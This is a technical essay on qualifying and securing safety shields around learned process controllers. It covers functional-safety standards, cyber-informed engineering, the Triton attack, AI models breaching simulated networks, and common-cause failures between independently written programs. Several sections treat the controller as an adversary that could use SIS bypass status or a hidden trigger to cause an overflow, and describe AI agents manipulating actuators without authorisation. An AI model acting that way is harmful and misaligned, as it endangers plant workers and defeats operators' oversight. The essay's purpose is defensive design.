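IEC 61508 treats design mistakes separately, using systematic capability, a grade from 1 to 4 for how much confidence engineers can have that design faults will not defeat a component. A component in a SIL 2 function normally needs a capability of 2. Microchip's *Rationale* explains that two sufficiently independent elements with a capability of 1 can together count as 2, but that this step cannot be repeated to reach a higher grade. Two shields written by different teams would be candidates, but probably not if both teams used the same plant model, since an error in the model would affect both shields.

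Finally, people who did not design the shield have to assess it. Many engineers could assess a level trip, but the assessors of a barrier filter would need to know nonlinear control theory as well as functional safety.

### A fixed threshold passes easily

The hardware costs about the same whatever algorithm the shield uses. Designs differ in how hard they are to specify, verify and keep unchanged.

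None of these is a problem for the tank's Simplex switch. Its logic compares one reading with 9.18 m and closes a valve, which takes a few standard function blocks. Engineers could even drop the check on the learned controller's command and act on the level alone. But they would then have an ordinary high-level trip with an automatic reset, set 0.32 m below the existing one, and the research on shields would have contributed very little to it.

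Simple limits on a learned component's output can restrict it so much that it ends up imitating the limiter, and the owner loses the benefit of having it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has reprinted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), describes this drawback. The tank loses 0.32 m of working level, which its owner might hardly notice, but a distillation column with many interacting limits could lose most of the region in which the learned controller is worth having.

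### An optimisation in every cycle

The tank's barrier filter would also pass, because its optimisation reduces to choosing the smaller of two numbers. A filter for a larger linear plant might pass too, where Mousavi and colleagues' explicit formula applies.

A predictive filter is much harder to qualify. Its solver repeats a calculation until the plan is good enough, and the number of repetitions depends on the state of the plant. IEC 61508's recommended techniques for safety software include a guaranteed maximum cycle time and a fixed allocation of memory and other resources. An exact filter took 197 milliseconds in one experiment, the slowest time listed, but an untested state could take longer. The solver may also fail to converge. If it stops early with a plan that meets every limit but is not the closest to the learned controller's command, this reduces performance but not safety. Stopping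 with no plan is safe only if the previous one is still valid.

IEC 61511 covers programs in restricted languages such as function blocks, and refers developers who use a general-purpose language such as C++ to the software part of IEC 61508. The coding rules in that part discourage creating objects and variables while the program runs, and allow only limited use of pointers and recursion. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, some of these rules do not suit modern object-oriented languages. Even so, a developer who wants to reuse an existing numerical solver may have to rewrite much of it.

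It may be better to keep the solver out of the safety function. With the division of work in Black-Box Simplex, an ordinary computer could search for a plan and the certified logic solver would only check it. For a reactor that needs a plan of 180 one-minute steps, the check would take 180 evaluations of the plant model (more if it has to allow for uncertainty), however long the search took. Its run time would therefore be predictable, but someone would still have to validate that model.

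### What a formal proof counts towards

Formal proof is one of the verification techniques in IEC 61508, so a proof is recognised evidence of systematic capability. It is better evidence than testing for the part of the design it covers. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, formal analysis works only for portions of an AI application because the application contains too much executable code. A monitor with a few hundred lines of code is much better suited to formal analysis.

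However, the proof has to hold for the code that the logic solver runs. A theorem about a barrier function usually concerns exact numbers and continuous time, while the logic solver rounds numbers and acts at intervals. The developer has to show that the program implements the theorem and that the compiler translated the program correctly.

A proof has no effect on λ in the formula above, so the tank's shield keeps its PFD of 0.02.

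A proof also cannot show that the requirements were right. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run when the water is high, and it must stop when there is methane because it could ignite the gas. No controller can obey both rules if high water and methane occur together, so the specification assumes that they never do. A shield that enforced both rules complied in all the training runs, but its success rate fell to zero when the researchers let high water and methane coincide. The entry in clause 10.3 on states that are dangerous in combination is meant to catch this sort of oversight before anyone writes the program.

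### A shield that repairs its own specification

Georgescu and colleagues' remedy is a shield that changes the specification while the system runs. They write the specification in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic that separates assumptions about the surroundings from guarantees about the controller. Software can build a shield from a GR(1) specification fairly quickly.

When a checker detects an event that breaks an assumption, the system pauses the learned controller, and a learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. A second program then tests whether any controller could still meet all the guarantees. If none could, the learning program also weakens the guarantees, and the software builds a new shield. In the mine, the rule about high water then applied only when there was no methane.

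The method worked in both test problems. In the mine, the adaptive shield complied in all runs, before and after the assumption broke. In Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen, the researchers made the oxygen run out twice as fast below a certain level. A shield with the original oxygen model failed, while the adaptive one kept the submarine safe. A shield built in advance from the corrected specification was just as safe and scored at least as well, so the advantage of online repair is that nobody has to foresee the change.

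The soundness theorem proves less than a plant engineer might think. It establishes that the new specification fits the observed events, that some controller can meet it, and that anything the old guarantees allowed is still allowed, so the guarantees can stay the same or get weaker but cannot get stricter. "Success" in the experiments means meeting the repaired guarantees. Under the repaired specification, the mine may flood while there is methane in it. That is probably better than an explosion, but it is still a choice between two hazards, and IEC 61511 requires people to make that choice in a review of the change before the new version goes into service.

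The new shield would conflict with change control because it would not have been reviewed, it would not match the safety signature, and the last proof test would have been of a different function. There would also be little time to repair the shield. If the tank is at 9.18 m and rising at full speed, the valve has to start closing within six seconds to avoid a demand on the SIS, and Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that repair can become a bottleneck for large specifications. Their method also needs a finite list of states, which many continuous processes do not fit neatly.

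Much of the benefit may be available without the conflict if, when an assumption breaks, the shield goes to a fixed safe state and the repair program drafts a new specification for engineers to review. This is realistic because the program's changes are in readable logic. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) propose a similar process for learned components in safety systems, in which retraining happens offline under human supervision and the new version replaces the old one only after fresh verification.

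Engineers could also verify several specifications in advance and let the shield switch between them. The safety requirements specification already has an entry for different modes of operation, and the Seaquest result suggests that a prepared shield can do as well as a repaired one. Jäger and colleagues' set of fallback controllers, all verified at design time, would fit this approach. Maderbacher and colleagues' growing safe set is a borderline case because the limits and the plant model stay fixed but the switching point moves. An assessor might accept it if the owner verified the program that produces the new proofs, but would have no precedent for doing so.

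### The standards at the end of 2026

The guidance that ISO/IEC published as TR 5469 in January 2024 remains current. Its treatment of a shield depends on where the AI is.

If the shield contains a neural network, TR 5469's three technology classes apply. Class I can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods to make up the difference. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. Deep learning models are likely to be Class II or III. Myklebust and colleagues expect AI inside a SIF only "in rare cases", and note that existing standards don't cover the extra stages it needs, such as preparing training data and watching for drift. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) likewise concludes that developers will have to fill the gap with alternative safety arguments.

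If the shield is conventional and only the controller is learned, the AI is outside the safety function. The example classification in the Bureau of Indian Standards text puts AI that changes the demand rate on a safety system at usage level C, which is a good fit for a learned controller on the tank. At that level the example allows only offline learning. Neural Simplex, which retrains the controller while the fallback runs the plant, would not qualify unless engineers treated each retrained network as a new version. Level D allows online learning, but only for AI that cannot affect the safety function at all because of segregation and behaviour control. A vendor's claim that a SIL-rated shield moves the controller to level D would look weak as long as the controller can still cause demands.

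Firm requirements are supposed to come from ISO/IEC TS 22440. On 6 May 2024, ISO/IEC deleted its project for a single document and registered Part 1 of a new series. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, experts from the AI committee and the functional safety committee are writing the series together. The series was still in draft on 11 April 2026, when the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed, and there is no sign that any part has been published since. Part 1's scope includes conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI. But Part 1 is for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards, so it seems unlikely to raise the limit of 10 in IEC 61511.

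Voting on the final draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then the 2010 edition applies. The catalogue entry for Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), lists a clarification on AI, which mostly refers readers to outside guidance. It also lists a clearer distinction between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability a component achieves, and new requirements on the independence of assurance work. The software part clarifies the requirements on formal methods and adds some on regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken what worked before. Both changes would help the developer of a proven shield, but the regression testing requirements would make a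 self-repairing shield harder to defend.

Plant owners work under IEC 61511, which has not changed. The complete set that went on sale in February 2026 still contains the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment. The new IEC 61508 has no binding requirements on deliberate attack outside the hazard and risk analysis, and it refers engineers to the IEC 62443 series on industrial cybersecurity.

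## The security case: rely on protection that software cannot disable

Some security engineers assume that an attacker has already broken into the plant's computers. They pick the worst accident the plant could have and look for equipment that would still prevent it without running a program, such as a float that shuts a valve or a pipe that carries away excess liquid. They don't rely on a shield or a modern SIS for this, because both usually depend on software.

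This is a stricter test than a proof or a SIL, because an intruder who can rewrite the shield or the safety program can invalidate either one.

### Consequence-driven engineering in four phases

Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE), a method from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, sets out this case most fully. It starts from the premise that a skilled and determined adversary who targets a network will get into it. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) assumes that this adversary has every password and physical access to the equipment, understands the process, and can afford whatever tools and expertise the attack needs.

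In the first phase, consequence prioritisation, a team of engineers and security staff lists the events that would cripple the organisation. The team drops those that nobody could cause through a computer and scores the rest by severity, largely ignoring how likely an attack is. In an example for electric utilities, each event gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on each of six criteria. The area affected, the length of the outage and the breadth of the attack each have a weight of 3. Safety and confidence in the restored system each have a weight of 2, and cost has a weight of 1, so the maximum is 70 points.

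The worked example is an accident that involved no attacker. A power interruption disabled the control system of a new power plant, and neither the auxiliary nor the emergency oil pump started, so a steam turbine ran down without lubrication. Repairs cost $12 million, and lost income came to $30 million. The event scores 38 points, or 54%.

These weights would not suit a chemical plant. Safety contributes at most 10 of the 70 points, so an explosion that killed several workers would score only 14% if it scored zero on the other criteria. Freeman and colleagues let each organisation change the weights, but raising the safety weight from 2 to 3 would lift that score only to 20%. A chemical plant would do better with a rule that sends every potentially fatal event to the next phase.

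The second phase, system-of-systems analysis, maps everything the event depends on, including maintenance, purchasing and suppliers. The team looks for unverified trust, where one part of the system relies on another without checking it. The finished map would be very useful to an attacker, so the team has to decide how to protect it before collecting the information.

In the third phase, consequence-based targeting, the team works through the same event from the attacker's side to find choke points where the plant could block or detect the attempt. The team identifies the access and knowledge an attacker would need and where they could get them.

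The fourth phase distinguishes protections, which make it impossible to cause the event by computer, from mitigations, which help the plant detect an attack, respond to it or recover afterwards. Idaho National Laboratory's example of a protection is a float switch in a tank filled by a pump that a programmable controller runs. The switch is separate from the controller and physically disconnects the pump from its power supply when the level gets too high, so a cyberattack alone cannot overfill the tank. The laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* describes such engineering changes as potentially deterministic mitigations, because they limit the damage without relying on anyone to outmaneuver the attacker.

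### The learned controller as the adversary

CCE normally assumes a human intruder, but engineers can run the same exercise with the learned controller as the adversary. In the tank example, suppose the controller has only the authority its owner gave it. It can read the measurements it receives and move the control valve freely, but it cannot log in to another computer. This limit is realistic for a policy like the one at Yokkaichi, which outputs only valve positions. If the controller were an agent built on a general-purpose AI model and had access to the plant's network, engineers would need to use CCE's harsher assumptions.

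The worst event is an overflow. If the tank holds petrol, the vapour could ignite, as it did at Buncefield. The policy could also run the tank dry and damage a pump, but that would be much less serious.

The second phase identifies several cases of trust. The shield and the SIS rely on their transmitters and valves, the owner relies on the vendor that trained the policy, and operators rely on screens that may get their data from the same station that runs the policy.

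In the third phase, the policy needs no access because it already controls the inflow. But an overflow also requires the shield and the SIS to both be out of action, and the policy has no authority to switch them off. To act while they happened to be faulty or bypassed, it would need inputs that indicated when that was. The best place to interrupt this phase is therefore the policy's inputs, from which engineers can withhold the SIS level reading, the bypass status and the maintenance schedule. The policy needs none of these for ordinary level control.

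Withholding that information is only a mitigation, because the policy might by chance request full inflow during a fault. A float switch at 9.2 m would protect the laboratory's model by cutting power to the control valve, which a spring would then close. The level would peak at 9.5 m, as with the Simplex fallback. The switch can sit at 9.2 m instead of 9.18 m because a float senses the level continuously.

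That float switch is itself a shield, so the security argument is only against using software in the shield. A Simplex switch that compares one level with one threshold can work without software, but a predictive filter that plans 180 steps ahead needs it. The float switch still depends on the control valve and has no effect if that valve jams open.

### Security PHA Review

Freeman and colleagues describe CCE as a considerable undertaking. Plants already have much of the necessary information in their process hazard analysis (PHA), which is usually a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team goes through the plant and lists what could go wrong, why, and which safeguards would stop it. Ed Marszal of Kenexis and Jim McGlone developed Security PHA Review to reuse those records.

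The team goes back through every accident scenario and marks the cause and each safeguard as hackable or not. A device is hackable if it is a computer that can communicate with other devices. An attacker can make a control loop misbehave, change an alarm's setpoint or put a programmable SIF into bypass. But nobody can use a network to make an operator add two bags of reactant instead of three, or to hold a spring-loaded relief valve shut. The team can set a scenario aside if the cause or at least one safeguard is not hackable. Otherwise, it looks for a physical safeguard to add.

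Applied to the tank, the review gives this result:

| Item | Role | Hackable? | Effect on the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller requests full inflow | Cause | Yes | Rises by 0.2 m/min |
| Alarm and operator response | Safeguard | Yes | Depends on the operator |
| Software shield | Safeguard | Yes | Stops by 9.5 m |
| Programmable SIS | Safeguard | Yes | Stops by 9.8 m |
| Flow restriction | Possible addition | No | Rises more slowly |
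| Mechanical float valve | Possible addition | No | Stops below 9.95 m |
| Overflow line | Possible addition | No | Stays below the rim until the catch tank is full |

Without one of the additions, an attacker could produce the whole accident from a keyboard. The additions are not equally good, however.

A flow restriction can be as simple as a metal plate with a hole in it, bolted into the inlet pipe. If it halves the maximum inflow, the level rises by at most 0.1 m/min. With the SIS disabled, the level then takes 5 minutes instead of 2.5 to rise from 9.5 m to the rim. This gives an operator more time to close a hand valve, but the tank still overflows if nobody does.

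A mechanical float valve stops the inflow. Suppose it sits in the inlet pipe as a separate valve, starts to close at 9.8 m and is fully shut at 9.95 m. If the flow falls in proportion to the remaining distance, then at a level L above 9.8 m the level rises, in metres per minute, by at most

0.2 × (9.95 − L) ÷ 0.15

This is the same rule the barrier filter uses, with an edge at 9.95 m and a γ of about 1.33 per minute, so a float and a lever enforce a control barrier function without a computer. The valve starts to close only at 9.8 m, the highest level the tank reaches when the SIS works, so it does not reduce the normal working range.

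An overflow line lets liquid keep entering the tank and carries the excess away. If the tank has a cross-section of 20 m² and the level rises 0.2 m per minute at full inflow, the inflow is 20 × 0.2 = 4 m³ per minute. The line must be able to carry at least that flow before the level reaches the rim. At that rate, a 120 m³ catch tank would fill in half an hour. The line protects completely only if the catch tank can hold everything that could still arrive.

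The review needs two changes when the cause is a learned controller. It counts a device as hackable if the device can communicate, but a policy with a hidden trigger or a harmful reward can misbehave without a network connection. The team should assume that an adversary can cause anything the policy can command, even if the policy runs on an isolated computer.

The other change is that engineers have to size physical safeguards for the worst set of commands an adversarial policy can give at one time. HAZOP teams commonly leave out accidents that need two unrelated failures at once, because the coincidence is so unlikely, but an adversarial policy can produce both. If the tank had a second inlet of the same size for use when the first was closed, the policy could open both and raise the inflow to 8 m³ per minute, twice what the overflow line can carry.

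### Triton

The threat of an attacker reaching an SIS was mostly theoretical until 2017, when intruders reached one at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. FireEye, the security company that disclosed the attack in December 2017, found that the intruders had gained remote access to the workstation engineers use to change the safety program. The intruders then used malware, now known as Triton, to try to reprogram the safety controllers. Some controllers detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and went to their safe state, which shut down the process.

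A US indictment made public in 2022 charges an employee of a Russian government research institute and describes two emergency shutdowns. The plant did not recognise the first, in June, as an attack and identified the intrusion only after the second, in August.

The attack showed that people other than authorised engineers can change a safety program. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent changes during operation, but somebody had left it in the position that allows changes. Plants can defend against this by keeping the key in the run position, raising an alarm when anyone turns it, and disconnecting the engineering workstation from other networks.

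Triton is strong evidence that capable attackers will target an SIS and can reach one. It is weaker evidence that they can disable one unnoticed, because the controllers failed safe and the plant stopped. But the shutdown was probably due more to a mistake in the malware than to the plant's defences. FireEye judged that the intruders were working towards physical damage. They could have shut the plant down much more easily without attacking the safety controllers.

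According to Marszal, an attack on the SIS alone generally achieves very little, because to cause a catastrophe the attacker must also make the ordinary control system start the accident. An adversarial learned controller can start the accident itself, so an intruder who disabled the SIS would not also need to break into the control system.

### What AI has done to the cost of an intrusion

Reaching the SIS at the Saudi plant took a skilled team and a lot of time. AI is making at least the earlier stages of such an attack much cheaper. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).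 An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The models had no login credentials, but a set-up error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The extra access matters little for a method like CCE, which assumes the attacker is already inside. It matters more that Zero Energy is an office-style Windows network without valves or safety controllers.

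AISI's separate Cooling Tower range simulates an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve it, in 3 of 10 attempts. That model is older than either Astra model. In earlier tests, Mythos Preview also completed 3 of 10 attempts on a 32-step office network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

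Attackers are already using AI against industrial equipment. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) describes an August advisory from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and others about AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens S7 controllers, which are widely used in industry. The attackers disguised the scripts as monitoring tools and used them for reconnaissance. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years.

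After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It expects freely downloadable models to match Astra's cyber ability during 2027. Few process plants can patch within hours, because some of their equipment is too old to patch and a change to an SIS needs a review and a test, often during a shutdown. A float valve needs maintenance but no security updates, and advances in AI hacking ability do not make it more vulnerable.

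### The security assessment in IEC 61511

Plants that follow IEC 61511 already have to consider attacks. Since the 2016 edition, clause 8.2.4 has required a security risk assessment to find the vulnerabilities of the SIS. The assessment has to produce six things:

- a description of the devices it covers
- the threats that could exploit their vulnerabilities, including deliberate attacks on hardware and programs
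- the possible consequences and how likely they are
- the phases of the system's life in which it is exposed, from design to maintenance
- any further risk reduction the plant needs
- the measures that reduce or remove the threats

The clause does not prescribe a method. Marszal recommends Security PHA Review for most of the analysis and the IEC 62443 series for choosing defences. Where a physical safeguard is impractical, the review sets one of the four IEC 62443 security levels. Level 2 might be enough if the worst outcome is a minor injury, while an accident that could kill several people might need level 3 or 4. Security specialists then decide how to reach that level, for instance with encryption or two-factor authentication.

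The clause requires an assessment of the SIS, which does not include a shield that counts as control equipment. A plant with a learned controller could therefore comply without examining who can change the shield's limits or the policy's weights. A note to the clause lets owners include the SIS in a wider assessment of all their automation, and Marszal considers it essential to look at everything together. An owner with a learned controller should take the wider option, starting with how a newly trained model gets from the vendor to the plant.

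The notes also say that the duty can fall on the company that operates the plant, because a supplier usually doesn't know what a failure of its equipment would do there. A supplier that can explain how it signs its models still cannot tell whether a wrong valve position would spill water or petrol.

### Official guidance on AI in plants

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical processes. They worked on it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from five other countries. The guidance is voluntary. Its firmest statement is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they may be unreliable or invent information.

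Other parts of the guidance apply to a policy that moves valves, even though it is not a language model. Owners should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They should be able to switch AI features off and should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, which is close to what a Simplex switch does.

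These failsafes are incomplete by the standards of CCE. Returning to conventional automation helps if the learned controller is faulty, but not if an intruder also controls the conventional system. Manual control depends on people who still know how to run the process. The agencies warn that operators may lose that skill if they rely on AI, so this failsafe may weaken the longer a learned controller runs well.

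The agencies also prefer that plants push data out to AI systems rather than give those systems lasting access to the plant's network. That works for software that predicts when a generator will need maintenance. A closed-loop controller has to send commands back, so its owner cannot follow this advice completely. But the owner can restrict the return path to a few numbers, such as one valve position, and reject anything else.

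The official documents of 2026 do not seem to go further on plants. The one that sounds most relevant is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which the US standards institute NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October. It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because a recent executive order told US agencies to use the term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents.

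National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's controls. One of its examples, manipulating physical actuators without authorisation, is relevant to plants. But if a planted backdoor causes the action, the document treats it as instructed and therefore not primarily a control incident. That distinction helps investigators decide who is responsible, but the designer of the tank needs the inflow to stop in either case.

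### Where physical protection falls short

Some hazards have no passive limit. Unlike the tank, a reactor that produces its own heat stays dangerous after the feed stops, and no fixed pipe or plate can cool it. A relief valve can keep the vessel from bursting, but if the contents are toxic, it may replace an explosion with a toxic release.

However, protection can be active without being programmable. Marszal suggests safety functions that are entirely electrical or pneumatic. On a reactor, a temperature switch wired through relays could open a valve that floods the vessel with cold water from a tank above it. Similarly, a raised oil tank could protect the turbine that ran dry by feeding its bearings by gravity while the machine slows down. A non-programmable design would also work for the SIF on the liquid tank, since it only compares the level with 9.5 m. The plant would give up some of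 the self-checking that a programmable SIS provides, so technicians might have to test the relays more often.

Freeman and colleagues accept that a protection is sometimes impossible or undesirable. The plant then has to rely on mitigations that make an attack harder to carry out, easier to detect or cheaper to recover from. For those hazards, it again depends on software and on people noticing the attack in time.

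Physical limits also make a plant less flexible. Filling the tank from 5 m to 9 m takes 20 minutes at full inflow and 40 minutes with the plate that halves the flow. If the owner later needs the faster rate, somebody has to stop the plant and unbolt the plate, though this difficulty also makes the plate secure. Where possible, engineers should choose a device that acts only beyond the normal range, like the float valve at 9.8 m.

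Relying on protection that software cannot disable can reduce a plant's profit. Suppose a reactor is safe up to 120°C with one mixture and up to 90°C with another. A simple temperature switch cannot detect which mixture is in the reactor, so it has to act at 90°C or below for both. A shield could use the right limit for each, and the learned controller may be worth having only because it can run the first mixture above 90°C. The owner of such a plant has to choose between some of the profit and a safeguard that nobody can hack.

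Mechanical devices fail too. A float can stick, a valve can corrode, and an overflow line can freeze or clog. At Buncefield, the tank's gauge stuck, and the independent high-level switch did not work because it lacked the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. The switch was simple hardware, and it failed without any attacker. A team using Security PHA Review is therefore too quick to drop a scenario if its only reason is that one safeguard is mechanical, because someone still has to check that the device is the right size and works.

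A stuck float differs from a hacked SIS because the policy cannot cause it by sending a message. A purely mechanical float also sends no signal when it fails, so neither the policy nor the owner is alerted. A programmable SIS can raise an alarm when its transmitter fails, but a seized float may stay seized until a technician lifts it by hand in the next test. Adding a sensor to monitor the float would alert the owner sooner, and would be safe against the policy as long as the sensor's readings go only to people.

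## Whether the shield fails together with the controller or the SIS

A shield has to keep working when the learned controller fails, and the SIS has to keep working when the shield fails. Specialists in three fields call this independence, but they check for different things. Runtime-assurance researchers call a shield independent if its proof holds whatever the learned controller commands. Functional safety engineers check that one layer's failure doesn't make the next layer more likely to fail. Security engineers check whether an intruder with access to one layer could use that access to change another.

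A design can pass one of these tests and fail the others. If the tank's Simplex switch ran on the same computer as the learned controller, the switch's proof would still cover every command, but a power supply failure would stop both programs and one stolen password might give an attacker access to both. Two mechanical floats would satisfy a security engineer, but scale from the same liquid could jam them both in the same month.

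### What clause 9.4 asks engineers to assess

Clause 9.3 of IEC 61511 limits the credit for control equipment. Clause 9.4 deals with failures that layers have in common. As Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* explains, engineers have to show that such failures are unlikely enough for the risk reduction the plant needs. This applies between one protection layer and another, and between the protection layers and the BPCS, which includes the learned controller. The assessment has to consider four things:

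- independence, meaning whether one layer needs anything from another in order to work
- diversity, meaning whether the layers work on different principles
- physical separation, such as the distance between two sensors
- common causes that could disable several layers, or a layer and the BPCS

Separation does not guarantee diversity. Two flow transmitters may connect to the pipe at different points, but the same dirty fluid can plug both connections. A note to the clause gives a similar case, in which material that plugs a relief valve also plugs the SIS sensors.

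The clause gives no number for "unlikely enough", and engineers can usually rely on judgement instead of a calculation. Many companies leave this assessment until after the LOPA, when a small group of instrument specialists goes back through every credited layer. For a shield, the group would need someone who knows how the policy was trained, since several possible shared causes don't appear on any wiring diagram.

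### One transmitter for two layers

Suppose a level transmitter on the tank reads 0.4 m low while the learned controller keeps requesting full inflow. If the transmitter feeds only the shield, the shield switches at an indicated 9.18 m, when the true level is 9.58 m. The SIS, which has its own correct reading, has already tripped at 9.5 m. The shield acts too late to help, but the level peaks at 9.8 m and the tank does not overflow.

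If the same transmitter also feeds the SIS, the SIS trips at a true level of 9.9 m. The level can then rise another 0.3 m to 10.2 m, 0.2 m above the rim. A working shield would still prevent the overflow by stopping the level at about 9.9 m. But the tank now has only one effective layer instead of the two counted in its LOPA, and it overflows if the control valve sticks or somebody has bypassed the shield. If the transmitter freezes at 9.0 m, neither layer acts.

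A second transmitter of the same type solves only part of the problem. One widely used type calculates the level from the pressure at the bottom of the tank. If the liquid is 4% less dense than technicians assumed when they calibrated the transmitters, every transmitter of that type reads a true level of 9.9 m as 9.5 m. A radar gauge measures the distance down to the surface, so density does not affect it. Using one of each type removes this common cause of error.

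Using different software cannot compensate for a bad reading that the systems share. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that when AI models vote on a decision, models of different kinds still fail together if they all rely on the same faulty evidence, such as shared telemetry.

### Shared estimates, models and data

The learned controller and the shield can fail together if they share a state estimator, a program that uses temperatures, pressures and flows to calculate quantities the plant cannot measure quickly. One such quantity is the composition at the top of a distillation column, which a laboratory may take an hour to determine. Sharing one estimator saves work, but a wrong estimate can then cause a bad command and also let that command pass the shield's check.

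Bansal and colleagues prove a version of this for self-driving cars. If a safety layer takes input from a function that also feeds the learned component it guards, a single fault can get past both, so their design forbids this sharing. Engineers can give a plant's shield its own estimator with its own sensors. They can also restrict the shield to quantities that instruments measure directly, such as column pressure, though its safety margins would probably have to be wider.

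Engineers are also tempted to reuse the policy's training simulator as the shield's plant model because it is convenient. Suppose the simulator assumes that the tank's level rises by at most 0.2 m per minute, but a new pump has raised the maximum to 0.25. A policy trained on that simulator will tend to run the tank too full. The shield closes the valve at 9.2 m, as designed, but the level then rises another 0.375 m instead of 0.3 m, passing 9.5 m and tripping the SIS. The same wrong figure means that the shield has to act more often and that it acts too late. To avoid this, engineers can measure the maximum flow and the valve's closing time on the real plant, and have someone who did not build the simulator check the shield's figures.

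Shared training data can also make the shield fail together with the controller if the shield's model is learned. If the plant's records include no cold night with a half-blocked outlet, a policy and a shield trained on those records would have no information about that situation. The shield needs other data, preferably from tests in which engineers deliberately create unusual conditions.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured how much training on separate data reduces the correlation between the errors of two neural networks that classify handwritten letters. The correlation is 0 if the networks' errors are unrelated and 1 if both always fail on the same letters. It was 0.71 for networks with the same training data and 0.58 for networks with separate data. Each network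 in the second group got about 10% of the letters wrong. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 1% of letters, but a correlation of 0.58 implies about 6%.

### The same mistake in separate programs

Separating the people who write the specification is harder than separating the equipment. The limits for the control system, the shield and the SIS often come from one hazard study. Even separate programming teams may find the same parts difficult.

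In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). They studied N-version programming, in which several teams each write a version of the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. The method's promised reliability depends on the versions rarely failing together.

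Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked alone from the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

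Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two inputs eight failed at once. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one version. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is not true at limited precision. All the shared faults the researchers had analysed involved versions from both universities, so different backgrounds did not prevent them.

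The shared faults apparently did not come from the specification, whose ambiguities an earlier experiment had exposed. Knight and Leveson attributed the faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis. They had tested one small problem, and they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it fails. Some supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

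Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these versions failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake, in several programming languages and with models from different companies.

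Combining versions still helped. When the researchers let every possible group of three vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. The worst single version failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419 times. However, many groups failed exactly those 419 times, because voting removed the mistakes that one version made alone but not the one that versions shared.

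If an owner has one AI model write the shield's code and another review it, both may miss the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so two of the best models may not be very independent of each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this risk in security, where similar models write, review and attack a program and all miss the same flaw.

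### Whether different designs help

*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) warns against confusing independent development with diverse design. Two teams working separately may still choose the same method. To get diversity, someone has to require different methods, such as a fixed level threshold in the SIS and a predictive calculation in the shield.

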